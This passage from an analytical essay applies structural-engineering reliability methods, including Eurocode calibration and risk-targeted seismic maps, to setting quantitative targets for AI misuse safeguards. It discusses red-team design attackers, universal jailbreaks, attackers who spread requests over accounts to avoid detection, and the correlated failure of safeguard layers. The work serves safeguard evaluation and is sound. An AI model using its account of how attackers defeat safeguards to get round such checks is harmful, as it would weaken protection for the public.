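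The load factor still depends partly on the steel, because each α depends on both standard deviations. If the steel became more uniform, so that σ_R fell from 40 to 10, the correct load factor would rise to 1.28 even though the load had not changed. The Eurocodes, the European standards headed by EN 1990, avoid this by fixing standard values of α. Their recommended factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads, with separate factors for each material. If permanent loads produce a characteristic effect of 100 in a beam and people and furniture produce 80, the beam must resist 135 + 120 = 255.

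### How close the Eurocodes come to their target

The same few factors apply to steel frames, timber roofs and concrete columns, so most designs miss the target by some amount. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) computed β for 810 design cases covering nine combinations of material and failure mode, and weighted each case by how common it is. The average β for a 50-year period was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000.

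The mean β of 3.74 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 11,000. But if the β values were normally distributed with this mean and spread, the average failure probability would be about 1 in 3,000, because the weakest designs would contribute most of the failures.

Calibration reduces the spread. The committee chooses the factors that minimise

M = Σ w_k·(β_k − β_target)²,

where w_k is the weight of design case k. Köhler and colleagues did this as a trial, keeping the material factors fixed and allowing a separate factor for each kind of variable load.

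| Load | Current factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| People and furniture | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

The standard deviation of β fell to 0.24, but designers had two more numbers to look up. Under the same normal assumption and with the average β unchanged, the average failure probability would drop to about 1 in 7,000.

Putting the snow factor of 2.35 into a code would be premature. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) found in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that several countries' wind and snow maps already overstate the loads. Designs meet the Eurocode targets when this hidden margin is counted, and a committee that ignored it would raise the factors unnecessarily.

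Researchers also disagree about the average. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports averages generally above the target, but again with large scatter and a non-negligible share of designs below it. Croce, Formichi and Landi (2022), in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, show why such averages differ. For a steel frame under wind, assuming a heavier-tailed distribution of wind speeds lowered β significantly. The scatter seems to be the more robust finding, since it depends less on the model.

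Countries can also choose among three ways of combining loads. The first applies the full factors to everything. The second requires two checks, one with a reduced variable load and one with a reduced permanent load. The third is the same as the second, except that one check leaves out variable loads. The average β was 3.51 under the second method and 3.48 under the third, with slightly less scatter. Croce and colleagues examined the rules of 24 countries and found that 13 use the first method and only one uses the third. They consider the third method unacceptably weak for heavy structures. With a permanent load effect of 100 and a variable one of 10, it requires a resistance of only 135, compared with 150 under the first. Still, Köhler and colleagues note that after roughly 20 years of use, nobody has reported more failures in the countries with lower margins.

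AI developers should expect similar variation. A single classifier cut-off for chemistry, biology and cybersecurity could meet a target for missed harms on average but miss far too many in one domain. As with the beams, that domain would then account for most of the failures.

### The American earthquake rule

American earthquake design separates the load from the structure more clearly than the Eurocode factors do. Before 2010, the national design maps showed, for most of the country, the level of ground shaking with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of about 2,500 years. The code's term for this is the maximum considered earthquake. Engineers express it as a spectral acceleration, which is roughly the peak acceleration, in units of gravity (g), of a simple structure with a given natural period.

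Buildings designed for the same shaking collapse at different accelerations, because workmanship, materials and the details of the ground motion vary. If they all collapsed at exactly the mapped acceleration, each would have the same 2 percent chance of collapse in 50 years. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, treated the collapse capacity c as a lognormal variable, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in its natural logarithm and its 10th percentile at the mapped acceleration. A building therefore has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in the maximum considered earthquake, while the median building would withstand shaking 2.8 times as strong. The 10 percent came partly from simulations of typical code-compliant buildings.

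The yearly probability of collapse is then

P = ∫ H(c)·f(c) dc,

where H(c) is the yearly probability of shaking stronger than c and f(c) is the probability density of the collapse capacity. This is the first section's integral for load and resistance, summed over capacities instead of loads. Seismologists supply H, known as the hazard curve, and structural engineers supply f.

Luco's group calculated the collapse risk of a low building at two sites. The mapped accelerations were similar, 1.38g in the San Francisco Bay Area and 1.29g in Memphis, and so were the capacity curves. But the probability of collapse in 50 years was 1.1 percent in the Bay Area and 0.7 percent in Memphis, because the hazard curves differ in shape. In the Bay Area, shaking somewhat weaker than the mapped value is much more frequent than the mapped shaking, so a weak building is more likely to experience shaking it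 cannot withstand. Elsewhere in the country, collapse probabilities under the old maps differed by almost a factor of four.

They then fixed the probability of collapse at 1 percent in 50 years and solved for the acceleration. The design value rose slightly in the Bay Area, to 1.44g, and fell by a fifth in Memphis, to 1.04g. They chose 1 percent because it was roughly the average in the western United States under the existing maps, so this target too was calibrated to accepted practice. ASCE 7 adopted the rule in its 2010 edition (Kehoe and Freeman 2020, *Alternate Procedure for Development of Risk-Targeted Seismic Hazard*). The rule has had an exception near known active faults, where the maps cap the acceleration. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) notes that these caps leave the risk uneven, with higher risk mainly in coastal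 California.

The division of labour is useful because the two parts can change separately. A new fault survey alters the hazard curve but not the 10 percent criterion. A structural engineer can also defend the 10 percent figure with calculations and laboratory tests, without predicting when the next earthquake will come.

### The load on a safeguard

For a misuse safeguard, the load is the stream of people who try to get harmful help from the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as

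E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. N plays the part of the hazard curve, and P that of the chance of collapse in a given earthquake. Just as that chance depends on how hard the ground shakes, P depends on who is attacking.

A design attacker is an adversary whose skill, money, time and access are specified. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example for an imaginary developer, describes a fairly complete one called the novice actor. It also describes how the developer would represent each property in tests.

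| Property | The novice actor | How the developer represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little or no experience in the dangerous field | Red team members who are more competent on average |
| Money | Less than $30,000 | Red team with competitive resources, plus purchases of cheap jailbreaks |
| Time | More than two weeks on one attempt | A record of how many harmful requests each tester gets answered as the hours add up |
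| Access | An account with a hosted assistant, subject to identity checks and bans | A time penalty for each ban, based on how long a new account takes to get |

A novice with a $30,000 budget could buy a jailbreak on the black market, so the developer in the example buys any jailbreak priced below what a novice might pay. Under the time limit, someone who gives up after three days does not count as having made an attempt, which is reasonable if large-scale harm takes longer than that.

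More importantly, designing for a novice leaves out experts, organised groups and governments. Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore explicitly claims that the assistant cannot add to the risk except by helping novices along one stated route. Structural engineers rarely need such a claim for wind, because a worse storm is just further along the same curve. An expert is a different kind of load, and may need only one missing detail where a novice needs weeks of tutoring. A developer that cannot defend the claim about experts needs a second design attacker, much as engineers must check separately for wind and earthquakes.

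Anterola and colleagues cover a wider range of attackers by dividing their model of cyberattacks into tiers. On the routes they label AT1 to AT3, AI increases both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each of its phases, so five phases that each succeed 80 percent of the time give 33 percent overall. However, the phase probabilities do not depend on the actor's tier, so the model leaves out skill, the most important property to specify for a design attacker. Anterola and colleagues also describe their parameter values as illustrative, so the tiers are a useful framework but not yet a specification.

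Their treatment of access is more helpful. They multiply the expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 if the public uses the model through the developer's servers, and lower if the developer restricts access to trusted users. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then retrain the model and remove its safety layers. The same novice is a heavier load on an open model than on a hosted one, so a target that leaves out access is incomplete.

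### Scenarios in place of attack frequencies

Engineers who protect buildings against bombs also lack a reliable attack frequency, and they mostly do without one. A blast-resistant design starts from a scenario, an explosive charge of mass W at a distance R from the wall. Engineers combine the two into a scaled distance,

Z = R/W^(1/3),

because explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak pressure. A 100-kilogram charge at 20 metres and an 800-kilogram charge at 40 metres both give a Z of 4.3, so doubling the distance to the nearest parking space allows for a bomb eight times as heavy at the same pressure. The client then states the performance it wants, for example that the walls may be damaged beyond repair but the floors must stay up. Nobody has to say how many truck bombs to expect per century.

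The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) supports this way of working. According to the report, the techniques for evaluating the effects of blast are well understood, but historical data will rarely yield statistically valid attack frequencies. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) has the same priorities. Its method starts with plausible attacks on a given asset, works out consequences and vulnerability, and only then estimates how likely the attacks are, in order to compare costs and benefits. It is hard to decide how much to spend without some estimate of attack frequency.

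Nuclear security has a more formal version, the design basis threat, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers a power plant must be able to defeat. They are well trained, willing to kill and to die, armed with automatic weapons and explosives, and possibly helped by an insider. The description also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. The operator has to prevent significant damage to the reactor core, and mock assaults test whether its guards can do so. The rule does not include a probability that such an attack will happen.

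The Commission also does not require operators to defend against an enemy state, which is the government's job. Specifying a design attacker could divide responsibility for AI misuse in the same way, with the developer responsible for defending against attackers up to the specified level and the government against stronger ones.

Specifying a scenario still requires a judgement about frequency. A regulator that requires defences against a small armed team but not against a hundred soldiers has decided, without writing down a number, that the larger assault is too unlikely to plan for or too expensive to stop. For AI, choosing a lone novice with $30,000 as the attacker involves a similar unstated estimate.

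### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to giving safeguards the kind of target used in structural engineering is that attacks have no stable distribution. Analysts of natural hazards often compute risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. For a river, these are the probability of a flood, the probability that the levee fails in that flood, and the resulting damage. The National Research Council accepted the three terms as a way to organise an analysis of terrorism but rejected multiplying them, because attackers look for places where vulnerability and consequences are high. Strengthening one target also changes the probability of attack on the others. An analysis that ignores this overstates the value of defences if attackers can switch targets, and understates it if the defences deter them. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already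 criticised the formula for ignoring correlations between its terms.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that even perfectly calibrated experts can be wrong about which attack is most likely. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns of the ranking picks the third because he expects the first two to be well defended and the last two to be too difficult. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker learned of it.

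Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if successful. The defender can defend one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or defend both lightly, cutting the deaths from a successful attack on either to 200,000. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from their figures, depending on what the attacker can find out beforehand.

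| What the attacker can test in advance | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether plan B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (chooses A if both will) | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who works only from the 30 and 60 percent figures will protect B, since B looks like the attacker's best choice. That is right unless the attacker learns enough to make A look better than B. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across everything the attacker might know, which here means defending both lightly.

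The example fits AI safeguards well. Anyone with an account can test requests on the real safeguards, whereas a terrorist can seldom rehearse an attack on the real target. Account bans slow this testing but do not prevent it.

Attackers also need to exploit only one weak point. If a safeguard has ten independent weak points and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of exploiting each, trying all ten gives the attacker about a 10 percent chance of success. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. Anterola and colleagues point out that a developer's safety measures are less effective when its competitors do not have comparable ones.

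Sharing makes the problem worse. Suppose that a novice working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Among 5,000 such novices, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.3 percent, and if that person posts it online, all 5,000 have it. Even if the 1 in 1,000 figure were measured correctly, it would be useless for estimating the number of missed harms. Structural engineers don't face this problem, because overloading a floor in one building doesn't make floors in other buildings more likely to fail.

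Attackers differ from natural hazards partly in degree. The National Research Council notes that climate change and construction alter how often rivers flood, and that better levees attract more buildings to the flood plain, which raises the damage when a levee fails. Even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10. Some kinds of misuse are frequent enough to count. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, so a rough load distribution for ordinary cybercrime is conceivable. For biological weapons, Anterola's group found the evidence too thin to support a quantitative limit. The objection is therefore strongest for the rare and catastrophic misuse that developers most want to prevent.

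### What a developer can still promise

A developer can answer much of the objection by promising performance against a stated attacker and leaving the number of attackers out of the promise. It might state that at most 5 percent of people who match the novice's description would get useful answers to most of a fixed list of questions within two weeks. This corresponds to the 10 percent chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. The test then includes the attacker's ability to adapt, because the red team may try anything, in any order, and learn from each refusal. The National Research Council accepts that mock attacks with real players can give some estimate of success rates, but warns that the results are often specific to one scenario. It also quotes JASON, a group of scientists advising the US Defense Department, which concluded that nobody can validate predictive models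 of rare events that have not yet occurred. JASON recommended working on smaller, testable pieces of the problem, such as a target that applies only to a stated attacker.

The obvious drawback of a conditional target is that it does not measure expected harm, just as the 10 percent figure does not predict how many buildings will collapse this century. To estimate expected harm, the developer also has to account for the number of attackers, using an uplift model.

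Clymer's group also rely on conservative bounds, which are assumptions meant to overstate the risk rather than understate it. They assume that the red team is more capable than the novices it stands in for, that the list of requests is representative of what those novices would ask, and that the safeguards under test are no stronger than the ones in use. These assumptions serve the same purpose as characteristic values and partial factors in a building code. But a code committee can compute the 98th percentile of snow loads from measurements, whereas a red team's superiority over novices is mostly a matter of judgement.

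It also concerns averages, and the attacker who matters may be far from average. If 20 testers and 5,000 attackers were equally skilled, the chance that the best of them was a tester would be 20 in 5,020, or 0.4 percent. The testers would have to be much more skilled than the attackers to make up for being outnumbered. Bounties help because they pay people in the larger group to report what they find.

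The remaining reply is to make the promise cover a short period. A building code has to cover 50 years because nobody can rebuild every beam when a new kind of load appears, but a developer can retrain a classifier in days. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer forecasts the risk only one month ahead, keeps testing after release, and promises to bring the risk down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, restricting access to the model if necessary. The forecast also has to cover a sudden failure of the safeguards, so that a jailbreak published tomorrow does not break the promise before the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues describe one month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

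Limiting each claim to a month seems to be the best answer to adaptation, because attackers can only change so much in that time. But the risk of error accumulates. If each monthly claim has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong in a year is about 11 percent. A developer should therefore state the yearly figure as well, just as EN 1990 lists β for both one year and 50 years.

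The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem, which happens at once when people post a jailbreak on a public forum. The developer may never notice a careful attacker who finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and spreads the requests over several accounts, and that attacker is probably more dangerous than the people on the forum.

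## Deriving a target for missed harms

A developer who promises that at most 5 percent of novices will get past its safeguards still has to show that 5 percent is low enough. One way is to start with a yearly amount of extra harm that someone has agreed to accept, then work backwards to the safeguard performance needed to keep harm below that amount. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to obtain the inputs and to turn the answer into a rate that a test can measure.

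### A harm budget

The previous section's harm formula also gives the harm that a model adds. With N serious attempts a year and average damage D per success, a model without safeguards adds N·Δp·D of expected harm a year, where Δp is the amount by which it raises an attempt's chance of success. If the safeguards let through a fraction f of the uplift and the accepted extra harm is H, then

f·N·Δp·D ≤ H, so f ≤ H/(N·Δp·D).

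Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 20 attempts a year, the model adds one percentage point to each attempt's chance of success, each success kills 10,000 people, and society accepts one extra expected death a year. Without safeguards, the model would add 20 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year, so f can be at most 1 in 2,000.

Expected deaths per year are an average over many years, in most of which nothing happens. In the example, the unprotected model causes one extra successful attack about every five years, and the protected one causes one every 10,000 years. One expected death a year therefore means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that 10,000 people die. People who would accept one death every year might not accept that risk.

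Errors in the inputs multiply, so if N, Δp and D could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the right value of f could be anywhere from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 74.

Uplift in the formula must be a difference, but researchers often report it as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it. A ratio of two could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 20 to 40 percent. The second rise adds 200 times as much harm per attempt, so f must be 200 times smaller.

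It also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a helpful model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose the chance of success without AI is 1 percent, and the model raises it to 2 percent and also doubles the attempts from 20 to 40 a year. Expected successes then rise from 0.2 to 0.8 a year. That is an increase of 0.6, compared with 0.2 if attempts had stayed at 20, so f falls to 1 in 6,000.

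### From evasion time to harm

A red team can record how long its members work and how many harmful requests they get answered, but it cannot observe f directly. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues assumes that safeguards slow attackers down and that many attackers will give up before they succeed. It uses three curves to convert the red team's records into expected harm.

| Curve | What it describes | Source |
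|---|---|---|
| Time-cost curve, p(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it | Expert judgement, plus tests of what the unprotected model can do |
| Willingness-to-pay distribution, f_T(t) | How long attackers are prepared to keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Evasion-cost curve, E(r) | Time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team results |

For any deployment A, the expected yearly damage is

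R(A) = a·D·∫ p_A(t)·f_T(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage per success. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift of the protected model is its risk minus the risk with no AI assistant at all:

U = R(A_post) − R(A_none).

The remaining step is to get the protected model's time-cost curve from the unprotected one. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days with the unprotected model. With safeguards, the same answers also cost E(r) days of evasion and bring the attacker to the same chance of success:

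p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The safeguards thus stretch the curve to the right. (The paper's equation for R(A_none) contains p_pre, the curve for the unprotected model. This appears to be a misprint for p_none, which the paper defines but never uses. As printed, the uplift could never be positive, because safeguards do not make attacks easier.)

This example uses invented figures that match the harm budget above. An attacker needs 120 answers and can use two a day, so getting them all from the unprotected model takes 60 days. Nobody succeeds without the model, and 7.4 percent of those who get all 120 answers succeed. The chance that an attacker is still trying after t days is e^(−t/30), ignoring any minimum length for an attempt. About 13.5 percent of attackers therefore last 60 days, and 7.4 percent of those succeed, so the average uplift is about one percentage point.

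If the safeguards add one day of evasion per answer, the attacker needs 180 days. Only 0.25 percent of attackers last that long, and f is 1.8 percent. To bring f down to 1 in 2,000, the safeguards must add 30 × ln 2,000, or 228 days, which is 1.9 days per answer, a figure that a red team can test.

The average delay is not enough. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable, and its lower end matters most. If one attacker in 100 finds a method on the first day that works for every request, f is at least 1 percent however long the others take. The patient end of the willingness-to-pay distribution matters as much. If one attacker in 100 never gives up, f cannot fall below about 7 percent in this example, because stopping that person takes something other than delay, such as a ban or an arrest.

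The paper lists six assumptions and says that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
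- They benefit from only a fixed number of answers a day.

The independence assumption seems the hardest to make conservative, because attackers share jailbreaks. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is also doubtful if the model attracts new attackers.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They advise caution when a conclusion depends on the model's details, and they warn that very conservative inputs would burden developers with false alarms. The method works poorly when a few answers are enough to do great harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any list of test requests to represent.

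### A sudden failure of the safeguards

The same model can estimate how much time a developer has after its safeguards collapse. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which novices begin attempts at random dates. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress. The simulation finds the point on the unprotected curve that matches their current chance of success and moves them along the curve from there.

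With the example parameters, the yearly risk passed the accepted limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer can take a month to react because of this lag, which exists because an attempt takes a long time even with full help. There would be no such lag for an attack that takes only days, a case the paper leaves as an open problem.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt an attack. A widely publicised jailbreak probably would, and the limit would then arrive sooner. However, the paper's pseudo-code seems to count progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the simulation did the same, it overstated the risk, and the true lag is longer than three months. The three-month figure also depends on invented parameters, so a developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

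### A budget for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues worked out a comparable budget for cybercrime. They concluded that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if its effective exposure fell to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Effective exposure is the release factor from the previous section, which is 1 for public access.

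They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assumed that AI adds between 2 and 20 percent more attempts. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year before AI, and 20 percent more, or 16 million, because of AI. They assumed that 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000, which makes the extra harm $19.2 billion a year. For attacks on large companies, they assumed that 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview had completed six of ten runs of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

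The table groups the ten kinds by attacker. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Attackers | Extra harm a year, public access | Assumed exposure if only vetted users have access | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill (phishing, common malware) | $26.4 billion | 0.1% | $0.03 billion |
| Organised fraud, ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 0.5% | $0.12 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $18.0 billion | 0.9% | $0.16 billion |
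| Elite and state-level | $0.25 billion | 4.5–9% | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

The allowed exposure is $1 billion divided by $67.9 billion, or 1.5 percent. On these assumptions, a programme for vetted users meets the limit, while public access with safety filters leaves $39.3 billion of harm and exceeds it. But the researchers guessed the exposure figures rather than measuring them. They offer the 1.5 percent as a figure for auditors to check, not as evidence that any existing programme achieves it.

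The allowed exposure depends little on how capable the model is, because most of the harm comes from the assumed increase in phishing, fraud and other simple attacks. Total harm would be about $80 billion if the model completed the simulated attack every time and $49.9 billion if it never did, which would put the allowed exposure at 1.25 and 2 percent respectively. The $500 billion baseline matters more. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which moves the allowed exposure from 7.4 to 0.74 percent.

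The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would lower the total, and AI's improvements to attacks that would have happened without it, which would raise the total. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the extra harm in the first two rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the allowed exposure would rise to 3.3 percent. If AI raised the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, that alone would add $16 billion.

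The $1 billion limit is also an imperfect match, because Anterola and colleagues took it from a California law that applies it to a single incident, whereas their total adds up millions of small thefts. The only conclusion they firmly endorse is that harm from unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines. That seems right if AI increases attempts by anything like the amounts they assume.

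### Why biology is harder

The same group declined to give a number for biological weapons. Researchers can use records of breaches and simulated attacks to correct a wrong estimate about cybercrime, but for biology, the number of sophisticated attacks per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attempt, and the death toll is hypothetical. The group also found no test that covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by more than one group. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest. They measured an uplift of 1.82 times for one model and 1.97 times for a later one, against a warning level of 2, but the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals.

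Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. He multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, the share who would not be stopped, and the chance that an epidemic follows, then considers how many people would die. He supposes that AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year.

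Under that estimate, f can be as high as 1 in 12,000 if society accepts one extra death a year, or 1 in 120 if it accepts 100. But Righetti's 90 percent range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250, so f is uncertain by roughly the same factor. Eleven reviewers gave similar, though somewhat lower, medians and equally wide ranges.

Uplift is one of the few inputs researchers can measure. For the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. According to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference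 was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed.

The trial measured a negative uplift, but so few people succeeded in either group that the result is compatible with an uplift of several percentage points. It would therefore be a mistake to put the measured value into the budget formula and conclude that no safeguards are required. The models have also improved since the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, which newer models do less often. So a measured Δp goes out of date within a year or so.

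Success in the laboratory is also only one step towards an attack. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent. Their median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Judging by these forecasts, a developer who put the fivefold increase directly into the harm formula would have overstated the danger.

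Forecasts also give a rough idea of how much safeguards could achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers also kept their models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, leaving an f of roughly 10 percent. The remaining 0.1 percentage points still amount to at least 100 expected deaths a year, far above the budget of one.

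Estimates like these can help a developer decide whether it needs a tenfold or a thousandfold reduction, but they cannot yet support a figure as definite as those in building codes.

### Queries, attackers and years

Once a developer has a budget, it must express that budget in the units its tests measure. Suppose a test finds that the safeguards let through a useful answer to 5 percent of harmful queries. An attacker who makes 20 independent tries then has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one useful answer. Holding that chance to 5 percent would require a rate per query of about 0.26 percent, or 1 in 390.

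The conversion also depends on how many different answers the attack needs. Suppose it needs eight, and an attacker who tries 20 times for each has a 0.64 chance of getting any one of them. The chance of getting all eight is then 0.64⁸, or about 3 percent. With 100 tries for each against the same safeguards, it is 95 percent.

The table shows the highest answer rate per query that keeps an attacker's chance of getting everything at or below 1 in 2,000. The rates are worked out from the invented budget and assume that every try is independent.

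| Answers the attack needs | 20 tries for each | 100 tries for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 205 |

The same target per attacker can therefore correspond to rates per query that differ by a factor of several thousand. The second row, which a developer might prefer because a serious attack needs many answers, assumes that the attacker must succeed eight separate times. With a universal jailbreak, one success brings all eight answers, so the first row applies.

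Real tries are not independent. A request that the classifier recognises may fail every time it is repeated, so 20 tries can give an attacker little more chance of success than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The safest course is to measure the rate per attacker directly, by letting testers try as often as they like, and to use the rate per query only to monitor weekly changes.

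The yearly probability is roughly the probability per attacker multiplied by the number of attackers. If each of 20 attackers has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting the model's full help in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent. Full help adds one percentage point to that attacker's chance of success, so the yearly probability of an extra attack is about 1 in 10,000. This corresponds to a reliability index β of 3.7, the JCSS table's target for minor consequences and a normal cost of safety. A committee used to structural targets would probably ask for a stricter budget, because ten thousand deaths are not a minor consequence.

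### Splitting the budget across routes and layers

Attackers can choose among several routes, and the harm from all of them counts toward the same limit. If a developer accepts one extra death a year in total and has four separate routes to guard, it could allow a quarter of a death a year for each. Closing one route also achieves less than it seems to when others remain open. If an intruder can get into a network by phishing or through a software flaw, and each independently works 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent. Blocking all phishing only reduces that chance to 30 percent.

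If safeguard layers on the same route fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Three equally good layers would then meet a budget of 1 in 2,000 if each missed no more than 1 harmful request in 12.6. That target looks easy to meet mainly because the calculation assumes independent failures.

Structural engineers deal with both arrangements. If every member of a frame is essential, the frame fails when any one of them does. With 20 such members, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the frame's chance of failure is about 2 percent if the members fail independently, and 1 in 1,000 if they always fail together. So every member can meet a target that the frame as a whole misses. If two members share a load that either could carry alone, the structure fails only when both do. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance for each member, the chance of that is 1 in a million if they fail independently,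 but 1 in 1,000 if they always fail together. Dependence between members therefore lowers the chance of failure in the first kind of structure and raises it in the second.

Even partial dependence makes joint failure much more likely. Members of one building face the same storm and may contain steel from the same batch. If the safety margins of the two load-sharing members are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both fail is about 54 in a million, 54 times what it would be if they failed independently. The chance is higher if the first member snaps suddenly and its load shifts to the second.

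*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) questions whether this kind of analysis carries over to AI. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers and how they connect, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. This objection is strong for a model's internals but weaker for misuse safeguards, because a developer can switch each classifier on or off and test it separately. The larger problem is that layers of safeguards tend to fail together.

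A universal jailbreak is the extreme case of what reliability engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once. Let c be the chance that an attacker has a jailbreak that beats every layer, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the layers' miss rates against everyone else. The overall miss rate is then

c + (1 − c)·m₁·m₂·m₃.

If the three layers together miss 1 in 2,000 and c is 1 percent, the overall rate is about 1.05 percent, 21 times the budget. Improving the layers against ordinary attacks would hardly change the overall rate. The exposure formula that Anterola and colleagues use for each form of release has a similar structure. They multiply four factors, for access, retained capability, speed of use and failure to detect misuse, and add a separate term for leakage, such as theft of the model. Lowering the four factors does not reduce the leakage term.

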